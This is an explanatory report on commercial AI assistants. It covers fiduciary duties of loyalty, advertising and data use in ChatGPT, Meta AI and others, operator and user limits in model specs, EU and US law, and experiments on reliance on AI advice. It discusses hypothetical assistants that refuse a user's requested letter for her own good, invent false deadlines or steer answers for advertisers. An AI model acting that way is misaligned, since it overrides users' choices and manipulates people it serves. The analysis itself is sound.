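Competition can also work against users' interests. Gabriel and Keeling warn that companies trying to create a winning product may over-optimise for users' preferences, and so build an assistant that people like but that does less for their well-being than it could. If users move to whichever assistant they enjoy most, they repeat the raters' mistake. Lange adds that users become more dependent on an assistant's developer as they build up a history with the assistant, and that they cannot verify for themselves whether it works in their interests. They would find it just as hard to check a rival assistant.

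### Duties of loyalty

Clients have to trust their doctors, lawyers and accountants, so the law imposes fiduciary duties on these advisers. They must act with care and in the client's interest, and must not exploit their position. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed extending such duties to online companies that hold sensitive personal information. These companies could not use what they knew about their users against their users' interests, even if no contract prohibited it. A company's duties would vary with the service it offers and the dependence it encourages, so Google would not necessarily owe its users everything that a psychotherapist owes a patient.

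Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that treating companies as information fiduciaries could work. In their summary of the argument, which uses Facebook as the main case, they point out that directors of a public company already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Only advertisers paid Facebook, so it had little economic reason to put users first. Providing access to its network required neither professional expertise nor vast amounts of personal data. They thought many of the harms came from the combination of Facebook's business model and its market dominance, and feared that fiduciary duties would displace stronger reforms.

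Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, answers Khan and Pozen's point about shareholders. Delaware corporate law, which they had in mind, requires directors to act within the law and exposes them to liability if they intentionally make the company violate its obligations, even to raise profits. If a statute gave the company duties to users, its directors would therefore have to ensure that it met them. Tuch adds that financial firms already work under fiduciary duties despite similar conflicts. This is a good answer about directors' legal position, but the economic incentive remains, and a company that earns more by steering its users will probably read its duties narrowly.

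Khan and Pozen's other objections apply less well to AI assistants than to Facebook. An assistant does give individual advice and often needs personal details to give it well. Some users pay for the assistant directly. The objection about advertisers would still apply to an assistant funded by advertising.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty that would bar companies from designing digital tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. The duty would arise when a company invites a person's trust and controls her data and what she experiences online, and she makes herself vulnerable in the belief that the company will not harm her. Such a general duty might be too vague to enforce. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022), they suggest adding specific rules in five areas,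 including personalisation and influence. Such a rule might forbid the recruitment site from using the woman's worry about her friends to sell her a vacancy.

Lange applies fiduciary duties directly to assistants that people use over long periods. In his view, a developer takes on these duties by designing an assistant that appears to act for its user and invites her to rely on it. Where control is divided, each party has duties for the part it controls, so the recruitment site would be responsible for its own instructions and the developer for the training. Lange narrows the scope of the duties partly to answer critics such as Khan and Pozen, and he intends them to complement regulation and competition policy.

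On this account, a conflict of interest is a breach even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. This rule suits advice that users cannot check, because the woman would not have to prove that she would have done better with a different answer. The developer would have to remove the conflict if it could. If it could not, it would have to keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train the model. If that failed, it would have to stop the activity.

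Lange expects this separation to be harder than in finance, where an adviser's commission is at least distinct from her advice. He argues that with commercial assistants, the measure of engagement is closely tied to what the company trains the model to do. But a company that keeps retention data out of training has a smaller conflict, though its managers may still consider retention when they choose which version to release.

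### Who decides what is good for the user?

A duty to serve users' interests requires someone to say what those interests are. Richards and Hartzog describe two forms of loyalty. A lawyer advises her clients but must then follow their wishes, even when they seem to be making a mistake. The trustee of a teenage orphan can refuse to buy sports cars and spend the money on housing or education instead. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's form for digital companies, because most consumers are relatively unsophisticated and have much less power than the platforms.

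A duty to serve people's best interests regardless of their preferences is more plausible for data than for advice. Few people have firm views on how a company should process their browsing records, and most would be glad if it could not exploit them. But a woman who asks for a resignation letter has a view about her job. If the assistant refuses because staying would be better for her, it treats her as a guardian treats an orphan. *Pernicious Loyalty*, an article on fiduciary law, argues that an agent exceeds the limits of loyalty when she pursues her principal's best interests but disregards his known preferences.

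Gabriel and Keeling propose that an assistant should benefit users when they ask for it and in the way they expect. Under this proposal, it can still disagree. If a user asks for a letter, for example, the assistant can write it, tell her in one sentence that she will lose her bonus if she sends it before Friday, and leave the decision to her.

Harms that build up slowly are harder to handle. Suppose a user has the assistant write every awkward letter for two years. Each request is sensible, but if the assistant always complies, she may lose the ability to write such letters herself without ever having chosen to. If it makes her try first, someone at the company that built it has decided that this skill ought to matter to her. She could say in advance which skills she wants to keep, for example by telling the assistant to make her attempt her own letters in Spanish but not her own tax forms.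 But if she then asks for a finished Spanish letter on a busy evening, the assistant has to go against either her earlier instruction or her current request.

The company has a financial interest in how it judges such cases. It may decide that users benefit from talking things through if long conversations earn it money, or that they value brevity if long conversations cost it money. Lange would require developers to give stronger reasons than usual when they change an assistant for users' own good, and to offer alternative settings where possible. Users could then decide more of these questions themselves, but the developer would still choose the default, and people tend to keep it.

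## What company documents and laws show about money, data and promises

Whoever pays for an assistant has some influence over its defaults. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's sources of income as consumer subscriptions, contracts with businesses, fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising. Anthropic's income comes mainly from businesses and subscribers, while Google and Meta can fund their assistants with advertising income from search and social media.

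Each source of revenue gives a company a different reason to shape its assistant's answers. A subscriber on a flat fee brings in no extra money by talking for longer, but she will renew only if she thinks the assistant is worth paying for. An advertiser wants clicks and sales, and cares little whether the person who clicked made a good decision about, for example, leaving a job.

OpenAI said at the end of August 2026 that its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. The whole company took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. The ads earn less than a dollar a year for each of its more than a billion weekly users, whereas a US subscriber to Go, the cheapest paid plan, pays $96 a year at the January price. The gap is partly because OpenAI had not yet brought ads to most countries. But it could also earn much more from each free user by showing more ads or choosing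 ads that lead more often to a purchase.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and saw them as a last resort, according to Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026). On 16 January 2026 the company announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test them. The test began on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. In updates to its launch post, also published in Romanian as *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced expansions first to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and then to the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

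By May, US advertisers could also reach people who had not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. Ads began in Europe in August. In October OpenAI added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* it reported a total of 89 countries with ads and more than 100,000 advertisers. In November Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026) relayed a report that Magnite and PubMatic, which auction advertising space in real time, would sell the space OpenAI could not fill itself.

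The plans that carry ads have stayed the same. OpenAI promises on its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, not to show ads on the Plus, Pro, business and education plans, or on accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Suppose the woman asks the free version of ChatGPT whether to resign. OpenAI lists job hunting among the goals people bring to ChatGPT, and jobs and education advertisers placed an estimated 10% of its ads at launch, according to figures in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. A recruitment site that wants to reach her writes an ad, describes in ordinary language the conversations where it should appear, and makes a bid, often a price per click. A language model infers what she wants from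 several turns of the conversation and the system runs an auction, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The winning ad appears below the answer, with a label.

In February OpenAI said that it would show the most relevant ad first if several advertisers competed. It now also weighs bids and expected outcomes, so a site that pays more could take the place of one that would suit the user better. In most campaigns, advertisers pay per click or have the system look for people likely to take a further step, such as buying.

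If personalisation is on, the system can also draw on her past chats, stored memories and the ads she has hidden or clicked, so a question about mortgages in March may help it choose an ad in May. If she turns it off, the system uses only the current chat and basic context such as her language and general location. In Europe, OpenAI needs users' consent to personalise ads. According to Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*, users there who refuse still get ads matched to the live conversation. OpenAI says on its help page that personalised ads are not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

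OpenAI says that it never gives advertisers a user's chats, memories, name or email. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and any messages the user chooses to send them through an ad. Under its European policy, OpenAI can also collect data from advertisers, including what someone bought after clicking. Many advertisers use OpenAI's Pixel, which, like other advertising pixels, is code that reports what visitors do on a website. OpenAI can therefore learn things about users that they never typed into a chat.

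### The promise about answers

OpenAI's central promise is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It says ads run on systems separate from the chat model, which by default cannot see them. If so, the model cannot simply read a sponsor's name in an ad and recommend it. But when choosing between two versions of the model, managers could still favour the one that leads to more conversations about shopping. OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust ahead of revenue, but people outside the company cannot see whether its managers do so. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but users may keep trusting a biased assistant if they cannot see the bias.

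OpenAI has already weakened a related promise. ChatGPT may show products when someone asks for help with shopping. In an earlier version of *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT chose these products independently and that no OpenAI partnership influenced them. In the current version, it states only that they are not ads, and lists the factors that affect the choice, such as price, reviews and the user's preferences. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* pointed out the change in November 2026.

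AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy* gives the cynical explanation that OpenAI wants to leave room for marketing partnerships to affect recommendations. The company may instead have wanted a less absolute sentence now that ChatGPT offers more ways to buy. OpenAI does not list payment as a factor, and the edit does not prove that anyone has paid, but users have lost an assurance. AdExchanger also reports that Amazon has already started to let brands pay to affect what AI search produces.

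Agents make the promise harder to apply. According to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*, OpenAI has not ruled out ads in dots, its agents that act without a prompt, but it does not use information from them to target ads. When an agent suggests a Sunday outing unasked, advertisers will want to be among the options it considers, and a label on a separate box would not reveal that influence.

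### How often ads appear

Deda's company, SE Ranking, ran the largest outside count of ChatGPT ads described here. On 23 July 2026 it collected answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 subject areas, and found ads under 12,974 of the answers (25.94%). The company sells search tools, including one that tracks these ads, so it benefits if businesses think ChatGPT advertising is important. The figure covers only prompts with a commercial purpose, so it is not the share of all conversations that carry ads. A smaller test by the advertising firm Floodlight, published by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, found ads on 16% of 550 product queries in May and June. The difference may come from growth in advertising or from the choice of products.

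SE Ranking measured how close each ad was in meaning to its prompt, and found that about 14% were no closer than ads paired with prompts at random. For example, someone looking for dating apps for a serious relationship would have seen an ad for a clothing retailer. Targeting ads by conversation was evidently still crude in July, though this does not measure how well it works for users about whom OpenAI has stored memories.

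SE Ranking found the advertiser's website among the answer's sources in only 3.63% of cases. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise but is weak evidence for it, because SE Ranking did not compare these answers with answers from accounts without ads. Citations are also an imperfect sign of bias, since an answer can cite an advertiser for good reason or favour one without linking to it.

Ads also appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. In February OpenAI said that ads could not appear near topics "like health, mental health or politics". According to its current help page, OpenAI instead bars them near "personal health" and accepts some health advertisers. A healthcare prompt need not be about personal health, as when someone compares the prices of electric toothbrushes, so the figure does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule. But it does suggest that the rule protects people less than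 readers of the February wording might have expected.

### Google and Anthropic

Google announced in May 2025 that it would test ads in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. SE Ranking had earlier run the same prompts through AI Mode and found ads on 29.45% of them, close to the ChatGPT figure, but on only 2.64% of healthcare prompts. Google often showed two ads side by side, and its answers cited the advertiser in 11.53% of cases. That higher rate does not prove favouritism, since a large retailer may advertise heavily and also be a useful source.

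Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, a post from February 2026. The company promised no sponsored links beside conversations, no influence by advertisers on Claude's answers, and no product placements that users had not asked for. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to encourage engagement. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping, and an assistant supported by ads has a reason to look for something to sell before exploring the cause.

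Anthropic can still change this policy, though it promised to explain itself if it did. The policy also costs Anthropic less than it would cost a company with a billion mostly free users. A company that relies on subscriptions still has a reason to encourage users to depend on its product.

### What companies do with conversations

Companies also use conversations to train their models. OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switches this off, and by default does not train on data from business customers. In August 2025, Anthropic started asking personal users whether it could train on their chats. When the choice first appeared, the switch was already on, so people who clicked through without reading agreed. Anthropic keeps the chats of users who agree for up to five years, and normally keeps those of other personal users for 30 days.

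ChatGPT's memory and training settings are separate, so a user can stop OpenAI from training on her chats while ChatGPT still remembers them. She can also clear the data OpenAI uses for ads without deleting her chats, and OpenAI then removes that data within 30 days. In a Temporary Chat, she sees no ads, and ChatGPT neither uses nor updates its memory of her.

Meta has most directly connected its assistant to its main business, advertising. It has used people's AI chats to target ads since 16 December 2025, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Proton sells a rival assistant, but Meta itself had announced the change that October. Someone who asks Meta AI about resigning might then see Instagram ads for training courses, and would have little reason to connect the two.

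In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also use people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to personalise its AI's answers (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). This use matters more for the advice itself. Users can turn off this personalisation, but Meta still receives the data. In Europe and the UK, people can also object to some uses of their data for AI under Meta's newer terms, according to Cole (2026, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*).

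Some of the practices people worry about are therefore company policy, and others remain fears:

| Practice | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI uses the current chat to choose an ad | OpenAI confirms it |
| OpenAI uses past chats and memories to choose an ad | OpenAI confirms it where personalisation is on |
| Meta uses AI chats to target ads | In effect since December 2025 |
| Meta uses activity on other sites to shape its AI's answers | Meta announced it in June 2026 |
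| OpenAI gives advertisers its users' chats | OpenAI denies it |
| Advertisers pay to change ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI denies it |
| Companies sell forecasts of what a user will decide | Chaudhary and Penn predict it |

Chaudhary and Penn expected companies to sell access to people's plans through bidding networks, and part of this now exists. A model interprets what a ChatGPT user intends, and advertisers bid to appear beside the conversation. But OpenAI controls where each ad appears, and no document shows it passing on its inferences or steering answers in advertisers' favour.

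### Whose instructions win

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, with defaults for everything else. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic likewise gives itself the most trust, then operators, then users, but says this is not a strict ranking because users have some protections that operators cannot remove.

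Under the constitution, an operator may restrict how Claude helps users but may not use Claude against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, help collect users' data illegally, or manipulate users against their interests with tricks such as false urgency. The recruitment site could limit Claude to discussing its own vacancies, but it could not have Claude falsely tell the woman that a job closes tonight.

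OpenAI's Model Spec sets some similar limits that no operator can override, including a ban on using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It also forbids models from adopting revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. This rule covers only goals that nobody with authority has given the model, so a shop can still instruct its assistant to promote the shop's goods.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reject flattery and unhealthy dependence. OpenAI wants its models to support users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who is good for them. It accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. This is a sensible test for skills that fade slowly, but Claude has to guess what a user would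 endorse, often from one short request.

A trained model can still break these rules, and staff can change its standing instructions later.

### What the law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Its main rule on manipulation applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
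- These aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to.

If the recruitment assistant invents a deadline, and the woman resigns without savings and cannot pay her rent, that could well meet every condition. If it hides a rival's vacancy and she takes a slightly worse job, the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply, even if she could prove what happened. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation of this kind. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Companies that break either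 ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 is therefore narrower than the fiduciary proposals, under which a conflict of interest can be a breach even if it causes no harm. European data law has so far affected assistants' advertising more visibly than Article 5 has. Meta argued that personalised ads were part of its contract with users, but regulators rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023, as Digiday recounts. OpenAI has relied on users' consent for its European advertising from the start.

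In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission enforces the ban and treats an ad as deceptive if its format misleads people about who is speaking or why, even if every claim about the product is true. In 2013 its staff wrote to search companies asking them to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. The Commission's endorsement guides also call for clear disclosure of any connection between a recommender and the seller that people would not expect and that might affect how much weight they give the recommendation.

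By the same reasoning, a company paid to have its assistant recommend a job site would have to disclose the payment prominently, and a line in its terms of service would probably not be enough. Experiments would need to test whether people notice such labels. The disclosure rules also do not cover every conflict of interest. They would not require a label if an assistant kept a user talking because long conversations help its developer, since no sponsor has paid for the answer.

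### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the terms, compare them with archived copies and record what appears on the screen. This is how people noticed the change to OpenAI's shopping page, and how SE Ranking counted ads. But outsiders cannot see which memories affected the choice of a particular ad, or confirm that OpenAI has deleted data it promised to delete.

Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* describes a low point in ChatGPT's links to sources three weeks after ads began. At about the same time, OpenAI had released a new model designed to combine information rather than list links. This kind of data cannot separate the effect of the ads from that of the model.

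Researchers could better test the promise about answers by opening many new Free accounts, turning ads off on a random half, and asking all of them the same commercial questions. If answers on the accounts without ads cited a given group of advertisers 3.6% of the time, the researchers would need about 6,200 answers from each set of accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4.6% on the accounts with ads. That is far fewer answers than SE Ranking collected. But this test would miss any influence that reached both sets of accounts, such as a decision to release one model to everyone because it led to more purchases. An investigator would need the company's internal records to find that.

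## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice at hand

Researchers can find out what people do with an assistant's answer by controlling the answer themselves. In most of the experiments below, they gave an assistant to some people and not to others, and in the first three they also randomly chose when the assistant would be wrong. They mainly measured how well people did with the assistant's help, and some also asked people how sure they were.

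### Right and wrong advice on reasoning problems

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people made a total of 9,593 attempts at seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

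In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some problems and the obvious but wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants could question it as much as they liked or ignore it.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chat window solved 71.0% when the AI was right, a rise of about 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was wrong, a fall of about 14. The paper's summary gives the fall as 15 points.

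These figures cover all trials, including the nearly half in which people never opened the chat. The difference from people working alone was much larger on trials where people consulted the AI, although Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes the 25-point rise as the result for those trials. People who opened the chat followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones, so they solved about 93% of these problems when the AI was right and at most about 20% when it was wrong. Part of the difference may come from which problems they chose to ask about.

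The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from this experiment alone. Across all three experiments, people followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of the trials where they had consulted a faulty AI. They rejected it and solved the problem in 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 7.1%.

Access to the AI also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, while people working alone averaged 65, and those who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. Because the AI was wrong about half the time, people using it solved only about 51% of the problems. They overrated themselves by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone.

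In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. On a problem without the AI, the time limit cut the share who succeeded from 46.9% to 32.6%. Accurate advice can more than make up for that loss. Under the time limit, people who used the AI at least twice solved 71.3% when it was right. When it was wrong, they solved only 12.1%, a lower success rate than without the AI.

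### What incentives and feedback changed

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery each time they got one right, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the AI, the share of its wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still followed more than half. The share of its right answers they followed also rose slightly, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad and were not just more suspicious.

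Everyone who got the money also got the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The feedback probably mattered a good deal, because people who learn that they have just copied a mistake have a reason to check the next answer. People who ask an assistant whether to leave their job don't get this kind of feedback.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which, as they use the term, the person keeps thinking about the result. Their measure does not separate the two cleanly, because they count every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, even by someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Participants also did not know that the researchers had made the chatbot give wrong answers, and they may have had good experiences with chatbots before. Some of their trust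 was reasonable, though less so for people who had just received feedback showing that the AI made mistakes.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. These are correlations, so they do not show that teaching people to distrust AI would help. People who distrusted it might also reject good answers.

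### How accurate does an assistant have to be?

Suppose *q* is the share of the AI's answers that are correct. Using the rounded figures from the first experiment, the average gain from having access to it, in percentage points, is

25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 15

The gain is zero when *q* is 37.5%, 5 points at 50% accuracy, and 21 points at 90%. On these problems, people would have benefited on average even from an assistant that was wrong more often than right, provided its accuracy exceeded 37.5%. An accurate assistant would have helped them greatly, even though they followed most of its mistakes. This is a strong argument for relying on accurate systems, but it assumes that people would consult the AI and follow its answers as often at every level of accuracy.

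The break-even point is low largely because the problems were hard. People working alone failed more than half of them, so a right answer from the AI could help more often than a wrong one could hurt. Someone who copied every answer would break even if the AI was as accurate as she was alone. The average participant got 46% right alone and would break even with an AI that was 46% accurate, but an expert who gets 90% right alone would need one that was 90% accurate.

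The third experiment roughly illustrates this. Money and feedback raised people's success rate without the AI from 42.4% to 64.2%, so they had less to gain from good advice and more to lose from bad advice. The table below compares their results with and without the AI.

| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Gain when the AI was right (points) | Loss when it was wrong (points) | Break-even accuracy |
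|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 25.2 | 14.3 | 36% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 26.1 | 11.7 | 31% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 16.8 | 18.7 | 53% |

In the third experiment each person answered only one problem without the AI, so the last two break-even points could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. But their direction is what one would expect, since motivated people do better on their own and so need a better adviser to break even.

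The 37.5% figure therefore does not apply to other questions, and it is correct only if all mistakes are equally harmful. If each wrong answer did three times as much damage relative to the good done by a right one, the break-even point would be about 64%. For advice about leaving a job, nobody knows *q*, and there is no agreed way to measure the damage.

A positive average also doesn't show that people can spot errors. Someone who copied every answer from an assistant that was right 90% of the time would gain about 44 points over the average person working alone, without noticing any mistakes. Better evidence is the gap between how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones, which was only 13 points in the first experiment. Gideon Nave told Wharton that a good system would help people when it is right without harming them when it is wrong. The chatbot in these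 experiments fell well short of that.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as declining, and a hesitant guess as an answer.

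The researchers chose questions about details that people rarely write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. So if people with access to the model declined to answer less often, the reason could not be that they had found a reliable source. In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask for the advice. In the last, called Study 4, it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

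| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so it must have led some of them to give up correct answers they would otherwise have given. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, people with the AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

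When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They could therefore expect to gain by answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 3, where a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question, people with the AI answered about 16% of the questions correctly and 76% wrongly. They would have lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

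Money made people more careful. In Study 3 they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and in all three experiments with stakes those who had the AI gave more correct answers. The researchers had predicted that money would lead more people to decline, but that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did. Money slightly increased declining in Studies 3 and 4, by about as much with the AI as without it. This suggests that people can still recognise their ignorance when they have a reason to, though 10 cents did not bring their rate of declining close to that of people who never saw the advice.

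The effect is large and appeared in all five experiments, but every experiment used the same six film questions. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, they would mostly be right to do so. The figures also do not show how often current assistants mislead people. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

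The result matters most for questions that neither the user nor the assistant can answer. If the woman asks whether her employer would match a rival offer, the assistant can produce a plausible estimate from very little information. She may then plan around that estimate, whereas without it she would have said she had no idea and asked her manager.

### Too little weight on the advice

Other people give AI advice too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Each person saw 30 statements, each with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true, and they explained to participants how accurate the estimates were. Participants could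 search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and learned the right answer after each statement.

People judged 73.5% of the statements correctly. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have got 73.3% right. The totals are nearly equal because people did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI's estimate was 50%, it was no better than a coin toss, but people got about 62% right by using what they knew or could look up. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it.

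People gave the AI too little weight relative to their own findings, mainly because they were overconfident in those findings. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined their own findings with the AI's estimate, and concluded that people gave the AI's estimate itself about the right weight.

They also put in less effort when the AI gave a confident estimate, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely. Cutting effort is sensible if the AI's estimate nearly settles the matter, and the researchers found that it made people's own information only slightly less precise. But spending less time on a question is a mistake if people then overrate what they found.

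The best arrangement was to let the AI judge the statements on which it had high confidence and give people the rest. The researchers predicted 75.1% accuracy if people saw the AI's estimates for the statements left to them, and 74.8% if they did not. They then tested five arrangements in a second experiment with new participants, and all the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. So people and AI each contributed something, but almost all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between them rather than from showing people the AI's advice.

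The human share of the benefit is shrinking. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people would still receive a substantial share of the statements, but accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided everything. These findings apply to facts that someone can look up and provide little evidence about decisions that depend on what the user wants.

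### How people can rely on AI too much and too little

People may follow most of an AI's mistakes in one experiment and give its advice too little weight in another, and the same person can do both at once. In an invented example, an AI is right about 90 of 100 true-or-false statements. A user rejects 10 of the 90 correct judgements and two of the 10 wrong ones. She has followed 80% of the AI's mistakes, which looks like overreliance. Yet she gets 82 statements right, eight fewer than if she had accepted everything, because she rejected more good advice than bad.

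Shaw and Nave's results fit this pattern. If their AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved as they did in the first experiment, people would have solved about 67% of the problems. They would have solved 90% by copying the AI's answer every time. Most of the shortfall comes from the many trials in which people did not consult the AI.

Telling people to trust AI more, or less, will therefore correct one mistake and worsen the other. They need to know when to trust it, which depends on what they can see of its reliability. Agarwal and colleagues showed people a number that accurately reflected the chance of error, while participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments saw right and wrong answers in the same confident style. This difference is a plausible explanation for the different results, but not an established one, because no experiment here varied it alone. The tasks also differed,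 and people may defer more over a puzzle or an obscure film than over a statement they can search for.

### Advice that corrected a bias

A good adviser can point out a mistake that most people make. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, tested whether AI assistants do this, using 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the scenarios they were given, which were built around well-known biases. One group had no assistant. A second could choose whether to use one based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but their assistant had instructions to ask questions rather than give answers.

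In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a library offered them a better room free. Money already spent on the hotel should make no difference to the choice. Without the assistant, the share who kept the hotel room was 29 percentage points higher if they had paid a non-refundable $300 than if they had paid a $30 deposit. Among people who had to consult the ordinary assistant, the gap was 16 points.

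In another, participants were taxi drivers who had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport. If bad luck then made their passenger miss a flight, people without the assistant were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time, compared with 10 points for people with it. The assistant also helped people ignore an irrelevant number. When a question about daily births in the United States first mentioned 50,000 instead of 100, the median guess rose by about 24,000 among people without the assistant and by about 2,000 among those who had to consult it.

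But the assistant made people more susceptible to a sales trick. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive package that included the print edition. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription at the same high price, a decoy that makes the package look like a bargain. The assistant correctly explained the decoy's purpose, then recommended the package as the logical choice. BIT found that the decoy had a larger effect on people who had to consult the assistant than on those without one. Explaining a bias can make bad advice more convincing, because the adviser appears to have taken it into account.

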